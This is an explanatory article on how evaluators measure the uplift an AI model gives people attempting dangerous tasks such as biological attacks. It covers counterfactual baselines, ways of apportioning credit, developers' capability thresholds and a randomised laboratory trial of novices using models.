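# Measuring how much an AI model contributed to a dangerous result reached with a human

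## The question and the four conditions behind it

In the study of AI risk, uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than the same kind of person can do with ordinary tools. Researchers measure it mainly for dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network, where they worry that a model will help people get past a point where they would otherwise have failed. AI companies test their own models, outside groups run other tests, and the results help determine how tightly to guard a model before release.

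Measuring a model's contribution requires a comparison because dangerous-looking output is a poor guide to danger. A model adds very little risk by reciting a fact that any search engine would have turned up, but a great deal by helping someone who would otherwise have given up reach a working result. The transcripts of these two cases may look much alike. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without access to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-teaming on this ground. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output, and they usually stop once it appears. Few red-team reports include a baseline, which is a measure of what motivated people achieve with conventional tools such as web search.

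A model can contribute to a dangerous result even when its facts are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much weapons-relevant information is already online, but that models let novices find it and adapt it to their own situation faster than they could by searching. Models can also supply some of the practical know-how that people normally acquire only in the laboratory. A model could therefore change who succeeds without writing anything new, so uplift studies compare people's results rather than the novelty of the text.

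In 2025 several large developers, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices towards biological weapons, though nobody had shown that this help, or "uplift", was large. Regulators face the same problem, since restricting a model reduces harm only if people without it are less able to do harm. But "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the term and finds definitions that contradict one another. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. Even a formal threshold can leave the amount of uplift unspecified.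 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that set a threshold of "material uplift" without defining "material".

### Three questions that sound alike

"How much did the model contribute?" can be a question about a population, about a single event, or about blame.

The population question is how many more people of a given kind would succeed if they had the model. An experiment can answer it by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing the results. The single-event question is how much an AI model contributed to one event that has already happened, such as a break-in, and no experiment can rerun that event without the model.

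Statisticians call this pair "effects of causes" and "causes of effects". *The Probability of Causation* (2017), a paper on statistical evidence in court, illustrates them with a woman called Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether an aspirin would help. Trials on other people with headaches give her direct evidence. If she takes the aspirin and the headache goes away, the trials are much less help in working out whether the aspirin was the cause, because some headaches go away by themselves and nobody can observe what hers would have done without the aspirin. The paper argues that epidemiologists who testify about one person's illness are in the same position, because their evidence concerns groups and applies at best indirectly to the individual. Analysts of cyberattacks often lack even the group evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, incident reports and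 threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution to AI, because a rise in attacks may have unrelated causes, and a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection.

Blame is a separate question. A model might account for nearly all of a rise in success even though the person who meant harm bears all the blame. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses milder cases, from peer review and journalism, to argue that a record of who contributed what is evidence but cannot settle who is responsible, because responsibility depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. A reviewer who submits a model's objections to a manuscript is still responsible for them, even if few of the words are the reviewer's own. The methods in the following sections address the population and single-event questions, but blame is for courts and institutions to decide.

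### Four conditions and an invented example

Every method for answering either question compares some of four conditions: nobody attempts the task, the person works alone, the model works alone, or the two work together. The person working alone has no AI but can use the search engines and documents that people normally have. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend running at least the last three conditions. They include the model working alone to catch cases where the person merely passes on what the model produced.

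The condition with neither the human nor the model is easy to forget because its success rate is usually zero, as it is when the outcome is a written plan. It is included because some outcomes occur anyway. Epidemiologists always include it, since people who neither smoke nor work with asbestos still sometimes get lung cancer, and the effect of either exposure has to be measured against that background rate.

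Suppose evaluators set a hard task and score each attempt as a success or a failure. The success rate is 0 with neither people nor the model, 0.10 for people alone, 0.30 for the model alone, and 0.60 for people with the model. These numbers are invented and deliberately simple, but they still support several competing answers to how much the model contributed.

| What someone might want to know | Calculation | Answer |
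|---|---|---|
| Gain from giving the person the model | 0.60 − 0.10 | 0.50, or 50 percentage points |
| Uplift ratio: performance with the model divided by performance without it | 0.60 ÷ 0.10 | 6 |
| Synergy ratio: joint performance divided by that of the better partner alone | 0.60 ÷ 0.30 | 2 |
| Interaction: joint result minus the sum of the solo results | 0.60 − (0.10 + 0.30) | 0.20 |
| Loss when the model is removed | 0.60 − 0.10 | 0.50 |
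| Loss when the person is removed | 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.50 + 0.30 | 0.80 |

The gain and the uplift ratio use the same two rates but can give very different impressions. A rise from 0.01 to 0.06 also has a ratio of 6, but it means 5 extra successes in 100 attempts, compared with 50 in the example. Vaccaro and colleagues make the ratio their main measure because it has no units, so evaluators can compare tasks that are scored differently. When people alone never succeed, the divisor is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. This is a sensible alarm, but it doesn't measure how much the model helped, since the ratio is infinite whether one assisted person in a hundred succeeds or all of them do. The highest ratio in their list of public studies is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4 on a planning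 task, and it compares average scores rather than success rates.

Unlike the uplift ratio, the synergy ratio shows whether people added anything to what the model could do alone. If people with the model had succeeded in only 30% of attempts, the uplift ratio would still have been 3, but the synergy ratio would have been 1, because the model succeeded just as often without them.

Interaction is the part of the joint result that exceeds, or falls short of, the sum of what each partner achieves alone. If the rate with neither partner is above zero, it must first be subtracted from each of the other rates. The size of the interaction depends on the scale, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) reviews the arguments for adding effects and for multiplying them. The choice can determine whether there is any interaction. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman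 and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. On the adding scale, drinking adds 2 and smoking adds 3 to the baseline of 1, so the expected rate for both is 6, half the actual rate. On the multiplying scale, drinking triples the rate and smoking quadruples it, so the expected rate is 12 and there is no interaction. The adding scale suits dangerous tasks because what matters is how many attempts succeed. It is also the only usable scale in the running example, because multiplying a rate of zero always gives zero.

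The last three rows of the table describe an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system or a record and seeing how the result changes. Removing the model lowers the pair's rate by 0.50, and removing the person lowers it by 0.30. These losses add up to 0.80, more than the pair's rate of 0.60, because the 0.20 from interaction is lost when either one is removed and so is counted twice. Adding the solo rates of 0.10 and 0.30 gives only 0.40, because that sum leaves out the interaction.

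Interaction is also an average, so it can hide how individual successes came about. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show this with an imaginary group of two patients, and the same example works with two tasks. Suppose either the person or the model could do task A alone, while task B takes both. Each partner alone then completes one of the two tasks, and together they complete both. The success rates would be the same if only the person could do task A and only the model could do task B, with no real cooperation. The interaction is zero in both cases, so the population question has the same answer. The single-event question of whether task B needed both partners has opposite answers, and the success rates don't show which case is true.

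### Why there is no natural share

Many people who ask how much a model contributed want a percentage, with the rest credited to the person. Whether such a percentage exists depends on how the two contributions combine.

If two workers build a wall and both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives each a fair share of the credit. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing sensible to count, because the wall required both jobs. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) used this example against attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin argued that assigning quantities to causes is conceptually impossible when they interact to produce a single event, and that it can be done only when the causes are wholly independent.

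Even if nobody can say how much of one man's height comes from his genes, statisticians can ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes. They use the analysis of variance, which does produce percentages. Most of Lewontin's paper is an attack on this approach. He objects that this is a different question, because the percentages depend on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population at the time. They can therefore change completely while the way genes and environments act stays the same. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with a breed of fowl that grows yellow shanks if it has certain genes and also eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others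 white, and concludes that the trait is entirely due to diet.

The same thing happens with the invented success rates. In a population where half the people have the model, the success rate is 0.60 with it and 0.10 without it, so the model accounts for all the variation between the groups. In a set of attempts that all use the model, half of them with a person involved, the success rate is 0.60 with the person and 0.30 without, so the person accounts for all the variation. If the four conditions are equally common, a standard analysis of variance assigns 76% of the variation between them to the model, 19% to the person and 5% to the interaction, although the interaction makes up a third of the pair's success rate. More than thirty years after Lewontin's critique, the philosopher Northcott extended it and concluded that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

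Some joint effects do divide cleanly. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010), an essay from 1988, gives the example of a particle pushed by both gravity and electricity. It makes sense to ask which force contributes more to the particle's acceleration, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two add. The question about genes and environment is phrased the same way, but it has no such rule of addition behind it. In the running example, the person and the model would resemble Sober's particle if together they had reached 0.40. Removing the model would then lower the result by 0.30 and removing the person would lower it by 0.10. These losses would sum to the pair's result, so everyone could agree on shares of 75% and 25%. At 0.60, the losses no longer sum to the pair's result, so they don't give shares that everyone could agree on.

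The remaining fractions overlap. In Rothman and Greenland's cancer figures, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) among people who smoke and drink would not have occurred without the smoking, and 8 of the same 12 (67%) would not have occurred without the drinking. Both percentages are correct. Such fractions need not add up to 100%, and their sum has no upper limit as more causes are included. Scientists once mistakenly rejected a high estimate of the cancer due to people's jobs because smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the total. Someone makes the same mistake by reasoning that if a break-in took great human skill, the model can have contributed only a little.

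The individual figures in the table are still useful. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the gain of 0.50, and someone worried about attacks that involve no person needs the model's solo rate of 0.30. Only dividing the 0.60 between the person and the model requires a rule for assigning the interaction. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) proposes such a rule for a patient exposed to both smoking and asbestos. The rule is based on what would have happened to that patient under each exposure alone and under neither. It assigns all the responsibility to a cause that acted by itself and splits it equally where both were active. The Shapley value, which averages what each partner adds over every order of joining, is another such rule. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the four success rates.

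## Choosing the people, the tools and the outcome to compare

Before the task in the running example begins, evaluators decide whom to recruit, what tools to allow the people working without the model, and what counts as a success. Afterwards, they decide whether to report a ratio or a difference. Each decision can make the same model's uplift look large or small.

### What current thresholds compare

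Developers make some of these choices when they write capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom they would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and there might be only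 hundreds of such specialists. The situation without the model could be, for example, a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023.

Anthropic adopted this version of CB-2 in May 2026 and applied it in its Risk Report that August. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, describes the earlier wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. In its own list of versions, Anthropic (2026) calls it a revision that better tracks "the threat model of concern". The change can affect whether a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet placed the model below CB-2. Under the older wording, that much help might have been enough to reach it.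 In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

The threshold for less skilled people has changed too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, quotes a definition that specified the attackers' money, time and tools.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Help that counts |
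|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | People with basic scientific training, funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise | Online resources of 2023 | Significant assistance |
| CB-1, July 2026 | People with basic technical training | Not specified | Significant help |
| CB-2, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Replacing a world-leading specialist |

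Other developers have chosen differently. In January 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues quoted OpenAI as tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Google as tracking assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's wording specifies novices and requires a comparison, but it doesn't define how much assistance is "meaningful". Google's wording specifies the type of harm but not who receives the assistance.

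Legal wording can raise a question that a trial measuring only uplift can't settle. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, uses the phrase "materially contribute", and Anthropic (2026) has recommended that other rules follow the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". A contribution can be material without being decisive. For example, if skilled attackers let a model draft most of their plan but would have succeeded without it, the model's uplift to their chance of success is zero, but a court might still find that it contributed materially.

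### Novices, trained biologists or expert teams

The reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, of whom 200,000 are trained biologists, and one person in a million would attempt a biological attack. On average, about 200 would-be attackers would be untrained and 0.2 would be biologists. If a model raises an untrained attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and a biologist's from 10% to 50%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.8 among the untrained and by 0.08 among the biologists.

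These invented figures assume that people with training are just as likely as others to want to do harm, but past attacks give some reason to doubt this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. If biologists were ten times as likely as other people to attempt an attack, the two groups in the example would add equally to the danger. An expert's attack might also kill more people.

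People who know what to ask, and who can tell a good answer from a bad one, will also get dangerous help from a model before novices do. Developers who wait for a trial to show uplift among novices may therefore act years after models began helping partly trained people past their particular obstacles.

The system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1 provides some evidence for this. Anthropic had experts and non-experts try to plan attacks, mostly with an earlier version of the model whose refusals it had removed. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Reviewers rated the experts' scenarios largely feasible and those of a group of science fellows on Anthropic's staff only marginally feasible. But the card doesn't compare these people with similar people working without the model. Experts would presumably have written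 better plans even without it, so the ratings show who is most dangerous with the model rather than whom it helps most.

Experts can also gain less from a model because they already know much of what it can tell them. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's speciality or skill with the model can change the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that the finding depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts.

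Many realistic attackers would fall between these groups, with scientific training but not in the field they need. Anthropic tested such people in a harmless exercise, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a PhD and someone skilled in using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of specialist expertise.

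That conclusion depends on how large the gap between generalists and specialists would be without the model, which the exercise didn't measure. Every team had the model, so the generalists might have come close to the specialists even without it. The only evidence against this is that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. A direct test of the substitution in CB-2 would compare generalists who have the new model with a team that has recruited a leading specialist but has only 2023 tools.

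An evaluator who can test only one group should choose the people whose success would change the decision. For CB-1, that means people with basic training. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic reasons that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, so a model would change little for them. Thezvi is unconvinced, arguing that making a feasible project much easier still matters. A trial that records only success or failure would miss those savings in effort and time.

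### Which tools the comparison group may use

The simplest baseline is the internet without AI, as in the running example, but evaluators can still set it too low by forbidding help that a real attacker could get, such as by posting questions on a forum or emailing a specialist with a cover story. The comparison group may then fail at points where a stranger's help would have been enough, and evaluators will credit the model with help that people could have got elsewhere. They can avoid this by giving both groups every realistic tool and withholding only the model from the comparison group.

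As AI becomes an ordinary tool, evaluators also have to choose whether the comparison group gets the tools of a fixed past year or today's tools. Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 policies both use 2023 as the reference year. The older text referred to online resources, while the current CB-2 footnote refers to the best AI models of that year, which gives the comparison group a capable chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the model with documents, search engines and ordinary software "already available", a baseline that changes as more becomes available every year.

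To see what a moving baseline does, suppose the model in the running example is the last of five. People succeed in 10% of attempts without AI, and each new model adds 10 percentage points to the success rate.

| Model | Success rate with it | Gain over the previous model | Ratio to the previous model | Gain over no AI | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2 |
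| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 4 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 5 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 6 |

(For model A, the "previous model" is no AI.) The ratio against the moving baseline falls with each release, even as success becomes six times as common. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Model D reaches that ratio against the fixed baseline, but no model comes near it against the moving one.

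Developers do use a moving baseline, comparing a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as more capable than earlier ones but "effectively similar" for assessing the risk from known weapons. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no higher. Such findings help developers decide whether existing safeguards still suffice, but even a long series of them wouldn't show how much attackers' abilities had risen since 2023.

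A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of overstating what withholding one model would achieve. For example, if model D is already on sale, keeping model E off the market lowers a person's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.50, a difference of 0.10. Measured against the fixed baseline, the gain is 0.50, five times as large. This objection is strongest when the existing model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, because its developer can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards. The objection is weaker when the existing model belongs to a rival and has working safeguards, since an attacker may be unable to get the same help from it.

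Evaluators also should not assume that attackers already use the best model on the market. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, which involved illicitly copying a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. A company can report only the misuse it detects, but this suggests that a baseline made up of the newest models may overstate the help attackers already get from AI.

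The moving baseline also creates a problem when every developer relies on it, because each can truthfully say that its release added only 0.10 even though together the releases added 0.50. In its policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

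Someone judging how dangerous people with AI have become therefore needs the fixed baseline, while someone deciding whether to release or restrict one model needs the moving one. The fixed baseline gets harder to run each year because search engines now offer AI-written answers and participants have learned things from chatbots that they can't unlearn. Evaluators can block the tools or reuse results from people tested years ago, but neither method fully reproduces what a person could do in 2023.

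### Knowledge, plans, hands-on work or speed

Tests of knowledge are the cheapest to run, and models do extremely well on them. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes beat specialists in their own subjects on a quiz about troubleshooting virology experiments. The company still concluded that a quiz isn't enough to judge the danger, and called for tests in which people work through something close to the feared scenario. A person may have the right answer on the screen and not recognise it, or lack the skill to act on it.

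Asking people for a written plan comes closer to the real task, since they have to choose an approach and put the steps in order. Experts can grade the plan without anyone making anything dangerous. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, they scored feasibility from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes). But graders can overlook errors that would make a plan fail in a laboratory, and so score it too highly. Reviewers of the model's work found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that proved to be guesses.

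Hands-on work exposes those errors, so it is the best evidence of whether people could carry out a plan. It is also slow and expensive, and counting only complete successes can hide real help. If a model gets people through nine of ten steps but they all fail the last one, the success rate is zero with or without the model. Evaluators can record each step as well as the final result, though a later step that nobody passes may still prevent an attack.

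Even hands-on trials use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, so success on the stand-in has to predict success on the real task. Nobody can check this against a real weapon, but Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking it on other safe tasks. They would score tasks for similarity and require results on the stand-in to explain, for example, more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. This is a modest standard, because up to three quarters of the variation could come from something else.

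For expert teams, speed may matter more than success. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, and warns that frontier models could accelerate them. If such a programme would succeed without a model, a trial that counts only successes will show no uplift, even if the model saves years of work.

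When a trial measures success by a deadline, the choice of deadline can change how much the model appears to contribute. Suppose a team needs 14 months without a model and 10 with it. The model appears to make the difference between failure and success if the trial stops after a year, but no difference if it runs for two. The 2024 policy allowed its imagined attackers up to a year, so it also fixed the deadline. Evaluators who record when each attempt succeeds can report the result for any deadline.

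### Ratio or difference

In the invented country, the uplift ratio is 5 for both novices and biologists, but in a thousand attempts the model adds 4 successes among the novices and 400 among the biologists. The difference in success rates with and without the model is a better guide to harm than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of people likely to try gives the expected number of extra successes. The novices were the larger danger because they included 200 would-be attackers, even though the model raised each one's chance of success by only 0.4 percentage points.

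A ratio shows more clearly than a difference in success rates that a model has changed what a kind of person can do, even when success is still rare. If novices go from one success in a thousand to five, the difference is only four in a thousand, but the rate has risen fivefold, and another fivefold rise with the next model would bring it to 2.5%. Thezvi is not much troubled by a ratio of 1.42, an estimate from a study of 2025 models. He is more concerned about gains of tenfold or more, and most of all about people becoming able to do things they previously had no reasonable way of doing.

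When success without the model is rare, a small error in estimating that rate can change the ratio a lot. If the novices' true rate without it were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5, while the difference would shrink only from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points. A trial would need thousands of people to tell those two baselines apart.

In the extreme case, the baseline is zero, which triggers the "novel-capability flag". But in a small trial, everyone without the model may fail even if such people sometimes succeed. Suppose all 20 people without the model fail and 5 of the 20 with it succeed. If the true success rate without the model were 14%, all 20 would still fail in about one trial in twenty, and the assisted group's 25% would be less than twice that rate. The flag is therefore reliable only when the comparison group is large or there are independent reasons to think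 that unaided people can't do the task.

Ratios have a further problem when graders award points instead of recording success or failure. Vaccaro and colleagues value ratios because they can be compared across tasks. That works for successes or tasks completed per hour, where zero means none, but not for most rating scales. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rise from 1 to 2 doubles the score. If the same five grades are labelled 1 to 5, the same improvement is a rise from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5.

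## Running a controlled trial with and without the model

Once evaluators have chosen the people, the tools and the outcome, they can run a randomised controlled trial to compare people with and without the model. They randomly choose who gets the model, give everyone the same tasks, and estimate the uplift as the difference between the two groups' success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The research non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial is a useful guide to running others because its designers had to solve most of the problems that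 such trials raise.

### From recruitment to analysis

Evaluators first write rules for who can take part, since the result applies only to people like those they admit. Active Site admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they had slightly less training than the science graduates described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

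Evaluators record participants' skills and experience before assigning them to groups, because participants may answer differently once they know whether they will get the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises evaluators to measure familiarity with AI as well as knowledge of the subject, and to balance the groups on both. Active Site measured both but balanced the groups only on whether participants preferred morning or afternoon sessions.

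An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. Staff couldn't see the list, so nobody could steer a promising student towards the model. Random assignment still left some differences, such as 12 people in the model group who had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the internet group. The statistical analysis allows for chance differences like this, but balancing the groups beforehand makes them smaller.

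Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment. If only the model group had taken it, the trial could not have separated the effect of the course from that of the model. The trial then ran for 39 sessions of four hours each. The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between models at will.

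To keep the internet group from using AI, the study provided participants' laptops and phones and used filters on the devices and the network to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. People in both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not email or message anyone for help. The trial therefore measures what a model adds for someone working alone.

Graders who know which group produced a piece of work may mark it more kindly or more harshly. To prevent this, two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. Participants still know their group because they can see whether they have a chatbot, so those in the internet group might lose motivation or try harder to compensate.

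Evaluators also publish their main outcome and method of analysis before they see any results. A trial with five tasks and several ways of scoring each one has many chances to produce a favourable result by luck. Before the work began, Active Site registered its main outcome, which was completing all three "core" tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). It registered the detailed analysis later, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. During the same period, it replaced one statistical test because successes were too rare for the original, and it lowered the standard for success on one task. Changes like these are much less worrying when the people making them can't tell which group will benefit.

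The last step is to decide how to handle people who leave. In this trial, 25 people dropped out or missed more than four sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted the dropouts' unfinished tasks as failures. On the cell culture task, this gave success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, with a P value of 0.059. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model group's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% and the P value was 0.025, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. This second analysis is less trustworthy despite its lower P value, because people were assigned to groups at random but did not stay or leave at random, and having a model may affect whether a struggling person gives up.

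### What random assignment establishes

Each participant has two potential results, one with the model and one without, and evaluators see only one of them. If Y(1) is a person's result with access and Y(0) the result without it, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe. Random assignment solves the problem for the average. Because chance chose the model group, its success rate is a fair estimate of what all the participants would have achieved with access, and the other group's rate is a fair estimate of what they would all have achieved without it. The average effect is therefore

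E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over everyone in the trial. In the running example this is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Evaluators don't need to know why some people are better at the task, because talent, patience and luck are spread across both groups by the same lottery. If people could choose whether to use the model, the keenest might choose it, and their keenness would count as uplift.

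The average gain doesn't show whether the model caused some people to fail. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 60% succeed with it, the gain is 0.50. The model could have turned half of all attempts from failures into successes and caused no failures. It could also have turned 60% of attempts from failures into successes and misled the 10% of people who would have succeeded alone.

The trial also measures the effect of having access to the model, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose a fifth of the people with access in the running example never open the model, and access has no effect on their results. The whole gain of 0.50 then comes from the other four fifths, whose average gain is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The 2026 guidelines recommend reporting the effect of access as the main result and this adjusted figure as a check.

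No such division gives the effect of skilled use, so evaluators would have to randomise skill too, for instance by giving a third group the model and several weeks of coaching. Comparing heavy and light users within the model group could mislead, because people choose how much to use a model, and those who are stuck may ask it the most questions. In the Active Site trial, usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Heavier users were at most slightly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Skill matters for judging danger because an attacker with months to prepare can become a skilled user, while a trial averages over everyone who had the model, including those who never learned to use it well.

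### What the Active Site trial found

On the main outcome, 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The table gives each task's results and the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
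|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Core: cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Core: DNA assembly | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Core: virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

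The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero. The main outcome depends on so few successes that two more in the model group would have reversed its direction.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the five tasks in a statistical model that assumes the effects are related, so that evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others. On a "typical" task of this kind, they estimate that access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. This is the estimate that left thezvi largely untroubled. For completing all three core tasks, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the better results on other tasks raise the estimate to 1.32. The combined estimate makes fuller use of the data than any single row of the table. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded,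 and it relies on the assumption that a model's help with one task is evidence of its help with another.

People with models also got further. A larger share of the model group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across four tasks. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can show up again at every later step. The gain in speed was clearest in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

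Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks, people with models grew less confident that the models were helping. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. For DNA assembly, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. This fits the results in the table, where cell culture has the largest gain and DNA assembly is the only task on which the model group did worse.

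### How many people a trial needs

An evaluator planning a trial has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. For success rates of p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

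The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. The last part divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People needed in each group |
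|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 11 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |

The first row is the running example, whose effect is so large that a tiny trial would detect it, although an exact calculation would require several more people for a trial this small. The last row is the invented novice attackers from the previous section, who were five times as likely to succeed with the model.

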